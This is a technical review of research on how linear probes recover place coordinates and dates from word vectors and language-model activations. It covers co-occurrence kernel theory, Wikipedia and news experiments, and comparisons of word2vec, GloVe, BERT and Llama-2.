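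After scaling, the towns' vectors are West (−0.66, 0.30), Middle (0, −0.61) and East (0.66, 0.30). A probe that gives the first number a weight of 1.52 and the second a weight of zero returns −1, 0 and 1. The table contained only associations, but its strongest component is position. As with the newspaper maps, the probe's labels still have to provide the scale and the direction of east.

### Why the components are waves

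The strongest component matches the true positions exactly for three evenly spaced towns, but only approximately for four. With four towns one unit apart, the true positions are proportional to (−1, −0.33, 0.33, 1), while the strongest component is (−1, −0.53, 0.53, 1). It rises more steeply in the middle than at the ends, like part of a sine wave.

The reason is easiest to see on a ring, such as the 12 months. Moving every month one place round the ring leaves the table of associations unchanged, so moving an eigenvector one place must produce another eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. Waves have this property, because shifting a sine wave gives a mixture of a sine and a cosine of the same frequency.

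Slow waves usually have the largest eigenvalues. Multiplying a list by the table replaces each entry with a weighted sum of all the entries, in which the nearest count most. Neighbouring entries in a slow wave are similar, so they add up, while the peaks and troughs of a fast wave lie close together and mostly cancel.

Karkada and colleagues prove that when items are evenly spaced on a periodic range, one that closes on itself, the components are waves whatever the form of the kernel. The kernel determines only how strong each wave is. For the months, the two slowest waves are a sine and a cosine with one cycle per year, and using them as coordinates places the months on a circle.

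Historical time has two ends. For such an open range, they solve the case of an exponential kernel, exp(−distance/σ), where a larger σ means that association reaches further. If the range runs from −1 to 1, a wave of frequency k has the eigenvalue

λ = 2σ / (1 + σ²k²)

With σ = 1, the three slowest waves have frequencies of 2.03, 3.29 and 4.91 and eigenvalues of 0.39, 0.17 and 0.08. The slowest wave rises through the middle three-quarters of the range and turns back slightly at both ends, so its values almost follow the order of the years.

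When the kernel's reach is short, the slow components no longer stand out. With σ = 0.05, association fades within a small fraction of the range, and the third eigenvalue is 94 per cent of the first, compared with 20 per cent when σ = 1. The components are still waves, but a method that keeps only the strongest could easily lose the slow ones among components that reflect other subjects.

### How many waves a probe needs

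A probe can add slow waves to approximate a straight line. For the open range with σ = 1, the slowest wave alone gives an R² of 0.95 for position when the data contain no noise. The second-slowest adds nothing, because it has the same value at equal distances on either side of the middle. The third-slowest straightens much of the remaining curve and raises R² to 0.99.

Position is harder for a linear probe to read when the range is periodic. It rises steadily around the ring, then drops back to its starting value where the ring closes, and smooth waves fit that sudden drop badly. A linear fit using one sine and cosine pair gives an R² of only 0.61.

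Karkada and colleagues prove a general limit on the error for evenly spaced items on a periodic range of D dimensions, provided that slower waves have larger eigenvalues. With r components and a very large number of items, the best linear probe has

squared error / variance ≤ (6/π²) / [(r/V)^(1/D) − √D/2]

V is 2 for a line and π for a plane. For large r, the limit falls in proportion to r^(−1/D), so it halves when r doubles on a line but needs four times as many components on a plane. Since the left-hand side equals 1 − R², the formula guarantees these scores:

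| Components | Lowest R² on a line | Lowest R² on a plane |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| 200 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 2,000 | 0.999 | 0.98 |

Dates should therefore need fewer components than maps. This isn't guaranteed for real vectors, because they also represent industries, languages and everything else that affects which words occur together, and only some of their 300 components will vary smoothly with location. The formula also describes the best fit to all the items at once, so it is of little use for predicting how accurate the probe will be on places it wasn't fitted to.

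### Why the years form a rippled curve

With an exponential kernel, the vectors of the years cannot lie along a straight line, even though dates are easy to read from them. The squared distance between two vectors is the sum of each word's association with itself, minus twice their association with each other. In the three-town example, the vectors of neighbouring towns are therefore √(2 − 2 × 0.368) = 1.12 apart, and those of the two end towns are √(2 − 2 × 0.135) = 1.32 apart. On a straight line the end towns would be 2.25 apart, so the middle town's vector has to lie off the line between them.

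With more points, the line of years has to keep turning into new dimensions at every scale. The vectors for 1900 and 1910 differ clearly, but those for 1700 and 1900 are hardly closer together than those for 1700 and 2000, because the association between years has already faded at a distance of two centuries. The line's two strongest components form an arch, and the weaker ones, which oscillate faster along the line, add ripples to it.

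The two-dimensional map of years that Louwerse and colleagues drew probably shows this arch. A linear probe can still read the date from such a curve. It combines the direction along which the years are most nearly in order with some of the ripples, which correct the spacing.

### Tests on years and American states

To test the predictions, Karkada and colleagues counted co-occurrences in 3.37 million English Wikipedia articles, about 2.7 billion words. They counted words up to 16 positions away on each side and gave nearer words more weight. They then built M for the 25,000 most common words and calculated the vectors directly from its eigenvectors. They did not run word2vec for this, so the experiment tests the assumption about distance and its consequences, but not whether word2vec learns these eigenvectors.

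The association between years roughly followed an exponential kernel, falling as the interval between them grew, once the researchers shifted the curve by a constant. They needed the shift because an exponential cannot be negative, while the association is negative for years that occur together less often than expected by chance. They then used the fitted kernel to predict the components for the years 1700 to 2020. Any two components plotted against each other should form a particular looping curve, and the Wikipedia vectors followed these curves closely.

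The curves have kinks around the two world wars, where they depart from the predicted shape. Wikipedia has so many articles about the wars that those years are not interchangeable with others, which breaks the assumption of symmetry.

The theory correctly predicted the waves' frequencies and relative strengths, but usually not their absolute strengths. One reason is that its simplest version assumes M has no negative eigenvalues, while about half of the real table's eigenvalues are negative. Karkada and colleagues give a weaker assumption that allows negative eigenvalues but is harder to apply.

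They also fitted probes to the years from 1900 to 2020, training on 60 years chosen at random and testing on 60 others. Training error fell as the number of components grew, at about the rate their formula gives. This confirms the formula only loosely, because they proved it for periodic ranges and this range of years is not periodic. Test error peaked sharply near 60 components, where the probe has just enough weights to fit every training year exactly. A ridge penalty removed the peak.

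For geography, the researchers used the 48 contiguous states. The states are unevenly spaced, so no formula gives the components, and the researchers calculated them numerically from an exponential kernel and the distances between the states' centres. The strongest components varied slowly across the country, and the strongest components of the Wikipedia vectors looked much the same on a map.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence for years. Karkada and colleagues chose the kernel's two parameters by eye and compared the maps by eye, with no measure of fit. They also do not report how association between states actually falls with distance. Their theorems do not cover a real map, which is two-dimensional and has edges and unevenly spaced places. When they calculated the components for an evenly spaced square grid with edges, the middle kept its shape but the edges were distorted.

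### What carries over to language models

The proofs apply to vectors computed from a table of pairwise associations. Nobody has derived the geometry of a language model's activations from co-occurrence. Karkada and colleagues instead tested their predictions on EmbeddingGemma, which turns a text into a single vector of 768 numbers, and Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google.

Gemma's activations for the years formed the same kind of curve, and both models had slow waves across the map of the states. This agreement was partly built in for the word vectors, because the researchers estimated the year kernel from the same counts that produced the vectors. Gemma learned from different text by a different method, so its agreement is more informative.

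The match is not complete. Gemma reads a year one digit at a time, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 had similar activations, which no kernel based on time would produce. For the states, Gemma's strongest component separated one-word names from two-word names, such as New York and West Virginia, and the researchers left it out of their comparison. They also gave the models the words "The location of the US state" before each name, which may have made geography more prominent.

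*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) looked for such curves without assuming any kernel. Instead of fixing the linear probe's targets in advance, Modell adapted it to find the smooth functions of latitude and longitude that the activations predict best. He applied it to the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, using 17,381 American places and 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020.

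In both cases, the activations predicted several functions of place or date, some more accurately than the coordinates or dates themselves. This fits the theory, in which the components are waves and a coordinate is only one of the sums a probe can form from them. Modell also changed the release years the model gave for famous works by shifting its activations along the curve for time, which suggests that the model uses the curve.

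His results do not show that distance-dependent co-occurrence produced it. When he rotated the functions to make each as localised as possible, many of the geographical ones picked out single states, and those for time picked out decades. Sums of many waves can form such patches, but so could markers that record which state a place is in. Nothing in a kernel that depends only on distance would make the functions follow state lines.

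### How association falls with distance

Geographers have measured the distance dependence that Karkada and colleagues assume for places. In *Terabytes of Tobler*, Hecht and Moxley (2009) tested Tobler's law on 22 language editions of Wikipedia. They counted links between articles about places, which differ from co-occurring names but also show which places writers connect. They grouped pairs of places into 50-kilometre distance bands and compared the share of linked pairs in each band with the share for any two articles on any subject.

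Across the 22 languages, an article about a place was on average about 245 times as likely as chance to link to another place within 50 kilometres. The excess shrank quickly and disappeared by about 650 kilometres, beyond which links were rarer than chance, in many cases less than a quarter as common. Up to 1,000 kilometres, the likelihood fell roughly as a power of distance, with exponents from −1.2 in Slovak to −2.2 in Dutch. At the average exponent of −1.6, doubling the distance cuts the likelihood by about two-thirds.

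All 22 languages showed the decline, so the assumption that nearness raises association is well supported. The form of the kernel is less certain. Hecht and Moxley compared a power law only with no decline, so their results do not show whether an exponential would fit better, and the Polish links did not follow a power law closely even at short distances. The curves also differed between languages, with French links dropping almost at once and Japanese links declining gradually, and Hecht and Moxley could not identify why.

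A reach of 650 kilometres is short compared with a continent. If word co-occurrence had a similarly short reach, the slow waves that cross a continent would be hard to pick out, as in the example with σ = 0.05. Names of neighbouring places might then give a good map of a region but a poor map of the world.

Counts of names mentioned together in the news fall much more slowly. Hu, Ye and Shaw (2017), in *Extracting and Analyzing Semantic Relatedness between Cities Using News Articles*, took more than 500,000 *Guardian* articles from 2006 to 2015 that mention any of 100 large American cities. They fitted a gravity model, which geographers often use for trade and migration:

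c(i, j) ∝ c(i) × c(j) / d(i, j)^β

Here c(i, j) is the number of articles that mention both cities, c(i) and c(j) are the numbers that mention city i and city j, and d is the distance between them. Dividing both sides by c(i) × c(j) leaves the ratio inside PMI on the left and a function of distance on the right. The gravity model is therefore a case of the distance-only assumption, with a power law as the kernel.

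The best fit had a β of 0.23, so doubling the distance lowers co-occurrence by only about 15 per cent. *Analyzing relatedness by toponym co-occurrences on web pages* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2014) found a similar value, 0.2, for Chinese provinces. It also found that distance matters less for co-occurrence than for people's movements.

Several differences probably contribute to the gap between these exponents and Wikipedia's. Wikipedia has articles on villages, stations and airports a few kilometres apart, whereas large cities are rarely so close. The British *Guardian* has little reason to report on local ties between neighbouring American cities. Hu and colleagues also left out pairs of cities that never appeared in the same article. If many of those pairs were far apart, leaving them out would make the decline look gentler than it is.

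Their model accounts for 65 per cent of the variance in the logarithm of the counts, but much of that may come from how often the papers mention each city. The theory depends on how much of the remaining association is due to distance, which the figure does not show. *Using toponym co-occurrences to measure relationships between places* (Meijers and Peris, 2018) likewise reports that a gravity model fits very well for Dutch towns in billions of web pages, but much of that fit may also come from how often each town is mentioned.

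Hu and colleagues then used a text classifier to sort the articles by subject and fitted the model to each subject separately. The percentages in the last column follow from the gravity formula:

| Subject | β | Variance explained | Fall when distance doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disasters and accidents | 0.61 | 48% | 34% |
| Environment | 0.43 | 46% | 26% |
| Crime and law | 0.37 | 55% | 23% |
| Politics | 0.32 | 60% | 20% |
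| All articles | 0.23 | 65% | 15% |
| Arts and entertainment | 0.21 | 69% | 14% |
| Sport | 0.08 | 51% | 5% |
| Human interest | 0.03 | 45% | 2% |

Hurricanes and wildfires affect neighbouring cities together, but celebrities and sports teams connect cities across the country. Sporting rivalries hardly help to bring neighbouring cities into the same article in this newspaper, although they might be expected to. The kernel for American cities is therefore an average that depends on the topics a corpus covers, and a corpus full of disaster reports should give a better map than one full of celebrity news.

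### Capitals, shared languages and borders

Some associations have nothing to do with distance. New York dominated Hu and colleagues' city networks for politics, science, arts and human interest, and Washington was far more prominent in politics than in other topics. Los Angeles and New Orleans, about 2,700 kilometres apart, were unusually strongly linked in the topic of disasters in 2014 because both had joined a programme to help cities prepare for them. *Analysis of co-occurrence toponyms in web pages based on complex networks* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2017) found that places in Chinese newspaper text are more likely to occur together if they have the same administrative rank or if one is part of the other.

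Links unrelated to distance need not stop a probe from reading coordinates. Karkada and colleagues analyze a case in which words have a season and also several yes-or-no attributes, each of which affects co-occurrence independently. The attributes then have their own eigenvectors and leave the seasonal waves intact. By the same reasoning, if capitals co-occurred regardless of location, the vectors would gain a component for being a capital, and a latitude probe could give that component zero weight.

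The calculation assumes that every combination of season and attribute is equally available. Language breaks this assumption because Spanish-speaking cities are concentrated in certain parts of the world. A component for Spanish would overlap with the waves, and a probe could not discard it without losing some location information. This may be why the regression that Gupta and colleagues trained still put Mexican and Spanish cities too close together.

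The language of the text can also introduce bias. *The Effect of Space-Language Bias on Toponym Co-occurence Derived Networks* (Nijman, 2022) compared networks of European cities from the English and French Wikipedias to measure this bias, and found that both networks still fitted the expected patterns.

Uneven spacing distorts the components even when association depends on distance alone. Suppose the middle of the three towns moves from 0 to 0.5. It is now three times as far from the western town as from the eastern one, but in the strongest component it is about nine times as far. The component exaggerates clusters, so a map based on the strongest components will tend to show groups of cities more clearly than the distances within them. A probe can correct this if it also has access to the weaker components.

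Borders have a similar effect but are harder to correct. For example, four towns might lie in a row, one unit apart, with a border in the middle and no text that mentions towns on both sides. With the same exponential kernel, the strongest component is then (−1, −1, 1, 1), which only labels the country. The order of the towns appears only in two weaker components, one for each country.

A probe trained on all four towns can learn a weight for each component and place every town correctly. If it is trained only on the western country, its training data don't show which end of the other country's component is east. Real borders weaken association without eliminating it, so some of the order should carry across. How much carries across would affect how accurately a probe places towns in a country left out of its training data.

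## Which co-occurrences carry the signal

Two cities can have similar vectors because writers mention the cities together or use the same words about each. Recchia and Louwerse located American cities from counts of place names alone, so being mentioned together can be enough to locate them, though it is less clear whether it is necessary.

Ordinary text mixes the two sources, because an article that mentions Memphis and Nashville may also put both names near *Tennessee*. Researchers have tried to separate them by writing artificial text and by deleting entries from a real co-occurrence table, and the results seem to conflict.

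### Artificial text about 20 cities

Avery and colleagues drew three maps of 20 invented cities, lettered A to T. The cities were in random positions on one map, in clusters on another and in a circle on the third. For every ordered pair of cities, they wrote a three-word statement, such as "A north_of B" or, in a second version, "A near_to B". Two cities counted as near if they were closer together than the average pair. Each version of a map had 380 statements and no other text.

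They built 12 corpora of 10,000 statements each, one for every combination of three maps, two kinds of statement and two ways of sampling. In the uniform corpora, every statement appeared equally often, about 26 times. In the distance-based corpora, statements about nearby cities appeared more often than statements about distant ones. (The paper's formula gives distant pairs more weight instead, but this is probably a mistake, since the maps made from PMI values would then have been badly wrong.)

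The researchers then used MDS to turn each model's similarities into a map and compared that map with the original. The table gives the lowest and highest bidimensional correlations across the six corpora of each kind. CBOW is word2vec's other algorithm, which predicts a word from the words around it.

| Model | Uniform corpora | Distance-based corpora |
|---|---|---|
| LSA | 0.20 to 0.41 | 0.09 to 0.87 |
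| CBOW | 0.11 to 0.77 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| GloVe | 0.06 to 0.77 | 0.88 to 1.00 |
| Positive PMI | 0.11 to 0.47 | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| Instance-based model | 0.83 to 1.00 | 0.84 to 1.00 |

With the more flexible affine fit, even 20 randomly placed points would have an average correlation of about 0.3. Most of the standard models' maps from uniform corpora were therefore little better than chance. The only clear exceptions were the two correlations of 0.77, both for the clustered map with compass directions.

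Avery and colleagues conclude that standard models need direct co-occurrence to reproduce a map. That result was almost inevitable in this miniature language. In a uniform corpus, every pair of cities occurs together equally often, so those counts contain no information about distance. The compass words add very little, because "A north_of B" always comes with "B south_of A". If a model ignores word order, every city occurs with *north_of* as often as with *south_of*, wherever it lies. The words for near and far show only how many other cities are near, which separates central cities from outlying ones.

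Real text about a city contains thousands of other words. Avery and colleagues mention that these words may help to tell cities apart, but their corpora contain none of them, so the experiment cannot test this. It does show that standard models can produce a good map when nearby cities simply occur together more often, and that a few relation words cannot replace those co-occurrences.

### Comparing cities through a third one

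The uniform corpora still described the maps fully, but in combinations of three words, such as A, B and *near_to*, which are lost in a table of word pairs. The instance-based model, which Avery and colleagues adapted from a theory of human memory, stores every statement separately. Given two cities, it retrieves the statements that contain both and removes the city names, leaving only the relation words.

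Suppose A and B are close together and both are far from C. The model compares A with B by how each relates to C. Statements about A and C contain *far_from*, and so do statements about B and C, so A and B count as similar. The model compares A with C by how each relates to B. Statements about A and B contain *near_to*, but statements about C and B contain *far_from*, so A and C count as different. The model adds up such comparisons over all the other words in the corpus.

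The memory model's maps were about as good with uniform corpora as with distance-based ones, so Avery and colleagues are right that the model does not depend on how often two cities occur together. Their claim that it is independent of first-order co-occurrence is too strong, because it needs at least some statements that name both A and C. They also changed how the model retrieves and compares words to suit this task, and their corpora explicitly state the relation between every pair of cities, which newspapers do not.

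The experiment shows that a text can convey more about places than its pair counts capture. A language model can also use combinations of words and their order, so in principle it could learn from explicit statements that have almost no effect on LSA or GloVe.

### Deleting the months from the table

Karkada and colleagues removed only the direct co-occurrences between months. In their Wikipedia table M, which covers 25,000 words, they set every entry for a pair of months to zero, the value for words that occur together as often as chance predicts. This changed 144 of the table's 625 million entries. They then calculated vectors of 1,000 numbers from the altered table.

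The months still formed a circle in the right order. (The researchers left *May* out when they calculated the circle because of its other meanings.) The dot products between the months' vectors were also very close to the associations the researchers had deleted.

The paper's abstract describes this as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but the researchers changed only the table, not the text. Deleting the sentences would also remove some co-occurrences between months and other words, which would make the test slightly harder. Karkada and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that did delete sentences to test analogies, such as the one between *king* and *queen*, and found that the analogies still held.

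The circle survives partly because the vectors are compressed. Vectors of 25,000 numbers could in principle reproduce every entry in the table, including the new zeros. The compressed vectors have 1,000 numbers, too few to fit every entry, so they fit the broad patterns, which make up for the zeroed entries.

For example, suppose the names of two harbour towns and 20 harbour words such as *ferry* and *tide* all have an association of 1 with one another and with themselves. If we set the four entries of the association matrix that involve only the towns to zero and keep only the strongest component, each word's vector is a single number. The product of the two towns' numbers is 0.85, close to the deleted value of 1. With two harbour words it would be 0.45, and with 200 it would be 0.98.

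### Why a few deleted entries hardly matter

Karkada and colleagues explain the result with a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that affects which words appear. For the months, it is the time of year that a passage is about. Each word i has a time t_i at which it is most common, and its probability in a passage about time t is

P(i | t) = P(i) × [1 + g(t − t_i)]

The function g is highest at zero and averages zero over the year. The model assumes that words occur independently of one another once the time of year is fixed. Averaging over the year then gives

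P(i, j) = P(i)P(j) × [1 + K(t_i − t_j)]

where K(Δ) is the average of g(u) × g(u + Δ) over the year.

Suppose g is a cosine wave with an amplitude of 0.8 and *ski* peaks in January. Then *ski* is 1.8 times as common as usual in passages about January and 0.2 times as common in passages about July. K is a wave with an amplitude of 0.8²/2 = 0.32, so two words that both peak in January occur together 1.32 times as often as they would by chance, and two words that peak six months apart do so 0.68 times as often.

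The association depends only on the interval between the two peaks, which is the symmetry that had to be assumed in the eigenvector theory. This is true for every pair of seasonal words, not just pairs of months. If 1,000 such words have peaks spread evenly over the year, the slowest waves in this example have an eigenvalue of about 160. The associations among the 12 months contribute only about 2 of that, so deleting them barely changes those waves.

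More generally, as the number of seasonal words increases, the large eigenvalues and the gaps between them grow in proportion, while the effect of deleting 144 entries stays the same. Karkada and colleagues show that in the limit of a very large vocabulary, the strongest components, and therefore the vectors, do not change. The proof assumes that every word in the vocabulary is seasonal, so it does not show how many seasonal words a real corpus needs.

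They tested this with small tables. When a table contained the 12 months and just 10 strongly seasonal words, with the same entries set to zero, the months still formed a circle. When the words *one* to *seventeen* replaced the seasonal words, the months did not return to the right order. The error was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of seasonal words, so using four times as many roughly halved it.

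The researchers chose the 10 words by how closely their vectors followed the known cycle of the months, which makes their success less surprising. Words drawn at random from the vocabulary also reduced the error, though more slowly. That result is more informative about ordinary text, since it suggests that many words appear slightly more often with the months of one season.

### What a test on cities would need

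The failure with number words explains most of the apparent conflict. Like *one* and *seventeen*, *north_of* and *near_to* occur with a city about equally often wherever it is, so when direct co-occurrence became uninformative in the artificial corpora, almost nothing else could replace it. Wikipedia has words like *ski*, *beach* and *hurricane*, and how often they occur with a city does depend on where it is. Both results make sense if direct co-occurrence is necessary only when no other words vary in frequency with location.

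Adding regional words to the artificial text would test whether shared vocabulary is enough for LSA and GloVe to recover the map. For example, statements about southern cities might include *olive*, while every pair of cities still appeared together equally often.

A second test would take a co-occurrence table built from Wikipedia and set every entry for a pair of cities to zero. Karkada and colleagues report this kind of deletion only for months, though they say a similar argument can be made for geography. Nobody appears to have published the test for cities.

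*Onomastics 2.0* (2013) compared the distances between cities with several measures of their similarity in a Wikipedia co-occurrence network. Only the cosine and the Jaccard coefficient, which is the share of two items' neighbours that they have in common, correlated with distance. Both measures compare the neighbours of two names, which suggests that higher-order co-occurrence carries the signal. But those neighbours may include the names of other cities, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of ordinary vocabulary. It also averaged the distances within 1,000 bands of similarity, which hides how much individual pairs vary.

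The month result may apply only partly to cities. Two slow waves are enough to order 12 months round a ring, but on a map the slowest waves separate only broad regions, and the order of neighbouring towns depends on weaker components. There are also far more cities than months, so deleting the entries between several thousand place names would remove a much larger share of the table's geographical information. The theory therefore suggests that the layout of continents and large countries would survive the deletion better than the order of towns within them.

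### Words that lean east or south

If shared vocabulary carries geographical information, some ordinary words should be more similar to places in one part of the world than in another. Barenholtz searched GloVe's vocabulary for such words by calculating the cosine between each word and each of 33,500 places, then correlating these cosines with the places' latitudes and longitudes.

British spellings were associated with places farther east, names of American universities with places farther west, and African, Australian and tropical terms with places farther south. The strongest correlations were about 0.45, so even the best single word accounted for only about 20 per cent of the variance in a coordinate. Barenholtz chose these words for their extreme correlations, so they show the kind of cue available but not whether a probe uses it.

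British spelling is related to longitude only indirectly, presumably because it separates places that British, Indian or Australian writers describe from places that Americans describe. About 30 per cent of the places in the dataset are in the Americas, so a word that marks this division will correlate with longitude across the whole world. The same word would not help determine whether Warsaw is east of Prague.

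The first version of the study found similar cues for temperature in a set of 86 cities. The words most associated with warm cities included *dengue* and *coconut*, with correlations of about 0.6. Those most associated with cold cities included *skiing*, but also *chemist* (−0.67) and *violinist* (−0.59). The last two reflect how often English text discusses European scientists and musicians, not an effect of cold weather. Two opposite words were enough for a rough estimate of latitude. A city's cosine with *cold* minus its cosine with *warm* correlated with latitude at 0.61.

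Cues like these may be one reason Barenholtz's probes did so badly on held-out continents, where the same vocabulary can go with different coordinates.

### Removing country names

Country names are a more obvious cue than spelling. To see how much a probe depends on them, Barenholtz took the GloVe vectors of 68 country names and found the 20 directions that account for most of their variation. He then subtracted the part of each place's vector that lay along those directions. For example, if a place had the vector (3, 4) and the country names varied only along the first axis, this would leave (0, 4). He then trained a new probe on the resulting vectors.

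Removing any 20 directions may cost some accuracy, so he repeated the procedure with 200 sets of random words. These matched the country names in number, frequency, capitalisation and vector length. He did the same for five other categories of words. Before any removal, R² was 0.47 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The table shows how far it fell, with the average fall for matched random words in brackets:

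| Words removed | Latitude | Longitude |
|---|---|---|
| Country names | 0.095 (0.032) | 0.091 (0.055) |
| Regions and continents | 0.053 (0.022) | 0.037 (0.032) |
| Climate and weather | 0.019 (0.008) | 0.004 (0.008) |
| Culture and language | 0.019 (0.020) | 0.017 (0.029) |
| Compass directions | 0.013 (0.007) | 0.005 (0.013) |
| Economic terms | 0.008 (0.008) | 0.006 (0.009) |

Country names matter most. Removing them lowered R² for latitude three times as much as removing random words did, and they were the only category that clearly mattered for longitude. Removing compass directions had no reliable effect on either coordinate, so there is little sign that the probe relies on text that describes places as northern or southern.

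Still, removing country names lowered R² only slightly more than removing random words did. The extra loss was about 13 per cent of the original R² for latitude and 7 per cent for longitude. The first version of the study found a much larger loss, with the same kind of removal cutting R² for latitude from 0.71 to 0.30. The newer figures are more reliable, because the first experiment used only 100 cities, about 20 of them for testing, and compared country names with random directions instead of the directions of real words. Random directions usually contain less of what distinguishes one word from another, so removing them does less damage and makes the country names look more important.

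Even when the loss is small, the probe may still be relying mostly on information about countries, because the procedure removes only the directions that country names span. Barenholtz notes that places in one country share a language, a currency and institutions, and the words for these can lie partly in the remaining 280 dimensions. A probe may therefore still identify a town as Peruvian from Spanish surnames and words about the Andes after the direction for *Peru* is removed.

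GloVe's information about places is therefore mostly about their region and country, and a probe pieces it together from many weak cues. Barenholtz also found that the predictions only weakly recover the order of places within a country, as expected if the whole country shares most of the cues. Direct mentions may contain finer information, since neighbouring towns appear together in local stories and towns at opposite ends of a country usually do not. Recchia and Louwerse could use those mentions because they kept the PMI of each pair of names, but compressing the table to 300 numbers per word probably loses much of this local detail.

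## Static vectors and language models tested on the same places and people

Most scores for static vectors come from one set of cities and most scores for language models from another, so a difference between them may only mean that one set was easier. A proper comparison uses the same names, training and test items, and probe for both kinds of vector. Liétard and colleagues ran one in 2021, and word2vec scored about as well as nearly all the language models they tried. Barenholtz ran another in 2026 with many more places and larger models, and static word vectors scored much lower than the language models.

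### Word2vec against BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2

Liétard and colleagues compared word2vec with two sizes of BERT, two sizes of RoBERTa, and GPT-2 on 3,527 cities of at least 100,000 people, taken from a public database. GPT-2 predicts the next token, as Llama-2 does. BERT and RoBERTa learn to fill in words hidden anywhere in a text, so their activations for a name can reflect the words on both sides of it.

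The language models processed three short sentences ending in each city's name, such as "She moved to X". The researchers averaged the activations over the last four layers and over all the fragments of the name. They then trained probes on 80 per cent of the cities and tested them on the other 700 or so. One probe was linear, and the other was a small neural network, which can also pick up nonlinear patterns.

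Their score is the share of the shuffled-label error that a probe removes:

score = 1 − (error with true coordinates) / (error with shuffled coordinates)

With the linear probe, word2vec's average error was 3,447 kilometres with the true coordinates and 6,870 with shuffled ones, so its score is 1 − 3,447/6,870 = 0.498. The appendix to Liétard and colleagues gives the errors in kilometres for all the models:

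| Model | Linear error (km) | Linear score | Nonlinear error (km) | Nonlinear score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2vec | 3,447 | 0.498 | 2,612 | 0.666 |
| BERT | 3,780 | 0.454 | 4,195 | 0.479 |
| BERT-large | 3,077 | 0.555 | 3,315 | 0.585 |
| GPT-2 | 4,498 | 0.364 | 4,613 | 0.424 |
| RoBERTa | 4,148 | 0.398 | 4,278 | 0.466 |
| RoBERTa-large | 3,686 | 0.466 | 3,876 | 0.517 |

Four of the five language models in this study were no better than word2vec, though later work often cites it as finding this of language models in general. BERT-large did better than word2vec with the linear probe and worse with the nonlinear one. On the study's 249 countries and territories, the two scored 0.58 and 0.57 with the nonlinear probe. A classifier that decided whether two countries share a border was right 85 per cent of the time with word2vec and 81 to 87 per cent with the language models.

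The ranking is less certain because the researchers used the same linear probe penalty for every model and did not tune it. A fixed penalty affects vectors with small values more, because they need larger weights to produce the same prediction. A different penalty might therefore have changed the order of word2vec and BERT-large.

Averaging over fragments probably hurt GPT-2, which processes text from left to right. If it splits the invented name Aldport into *Ald* and *port*, its activations at *Ald* cannot reflect the second half and would be the same for Aldbury. Only the last fragment's activations can reflect the whole name, and averaging dilutes them with activations from earlier fragments.

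Word2vec also had more training text, about 100 billion words of news compared with BERT's 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. The near tie could mean that BERT's layers add little, or that they made up for its smaller training text.

Every model's map was poor, with average errors of about 2,600 to 4,600 kilometres, accurate enough to suggest the right continent but little more. Liétard and colleagues concluded that language models extract limited geographical knowledge from higher-order co-occurrence. But the larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa did better than the smaller ones, which the researchers took as a sign that text contains more geography than these models had captured.

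### Six datasets and no static baseline

In a brief response to this study, Gurnee and Tegmark suggest that the knowledge it found was limited because its largest model had only 345 million parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. They say this model is 500 times smaller than the largest Llama-2 model, but that one has 70 billion parameters, which is only about 200 times as many.

They also object that earlier work covered only "a few hundred well known cities". This refers to older studies of word statistics, though Barenholtz reads it as a criticism of Liétard and colleagues. It is not quite right even about the older studies, since Gupta and colleagues used 1,645 cities. The objection about model size is reasonable and explains why the language models of 2021 did badly, but it gives no reason to think that word2vec would do badly on a larger set of places.

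Gurnee and Tegmark's own datasets are much larger. The world places come from a database built from Wikipedia and include lakes, buildings and railway stations as well as towns. Each had to have an article with at least 5,000 views over three years. For the historical figures, they tried to select the 350 most famous people who died in each decade. These are the R² values of their linear probes, at a layer 60 per cent of the way through each Llama-2 model:

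| Dataset | Items | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures, year of death | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books, release date | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| News headlines, publication date | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

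Accuracy rose smoothly through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Nonlinear probes raised R² for the world places by at most 0.02. Putting a question about the place's coordinates before its name hardly changed the scores, but putting ten random tokens there lowered them.

Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models learn more than superficial statistics, but they did not test static vectors on these datasets for comparison. Their probes also started at the first layer, so the results do not show how well the model's own input vectors would have done. Without either baseline, an R² of 0.88 could be far above what word associations provide or only slightly above it.

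Their other findings do not count against the distributional account either. Karkada and colleagues' theory predicts that a linear probe can read coordinates from co-occurrence vectors too, so the account is compatible with the probe's success on language models. Asking for the coordinates had only a weak effect, which suggests that the information comes with the name whether or not it is requested, as it does in a static vector.

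### The same names with averaged word vectors

Barenholtz supplied the missing baseline for two of the six datasets, the world places and the historical figures. He used Gurnee and Tegmark's training and test split and the same kind of ridge probe. He represented each name by the average of its words' static vectors. For word2vec, he used ready-made vectors for phrases such as *New York* where they existed, but averaging the separate words instead changed R² by at most 0.01.

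He also ran Llama-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B himself, giving each model the name alone and taking the activations at its last token. He chose the layer using only the training items. His scores for Llama-2-7B are within 0.01 of those that Gurnee and Tegmark reported, so differences in procedure are unlikely to explain the gap between the two kinds of vector:

| Vectors | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
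|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Word2vec | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| FastText | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

Static vectors account for about half the variance, which is a lot for a method that ignores word order and only averages the vectors of the words in a name. Barenholtz emphasises this result. An R² of 0.5 on these datasets is therefore no evidence of anything beyond word associations, and only the part above that baseline needs a further explanation.

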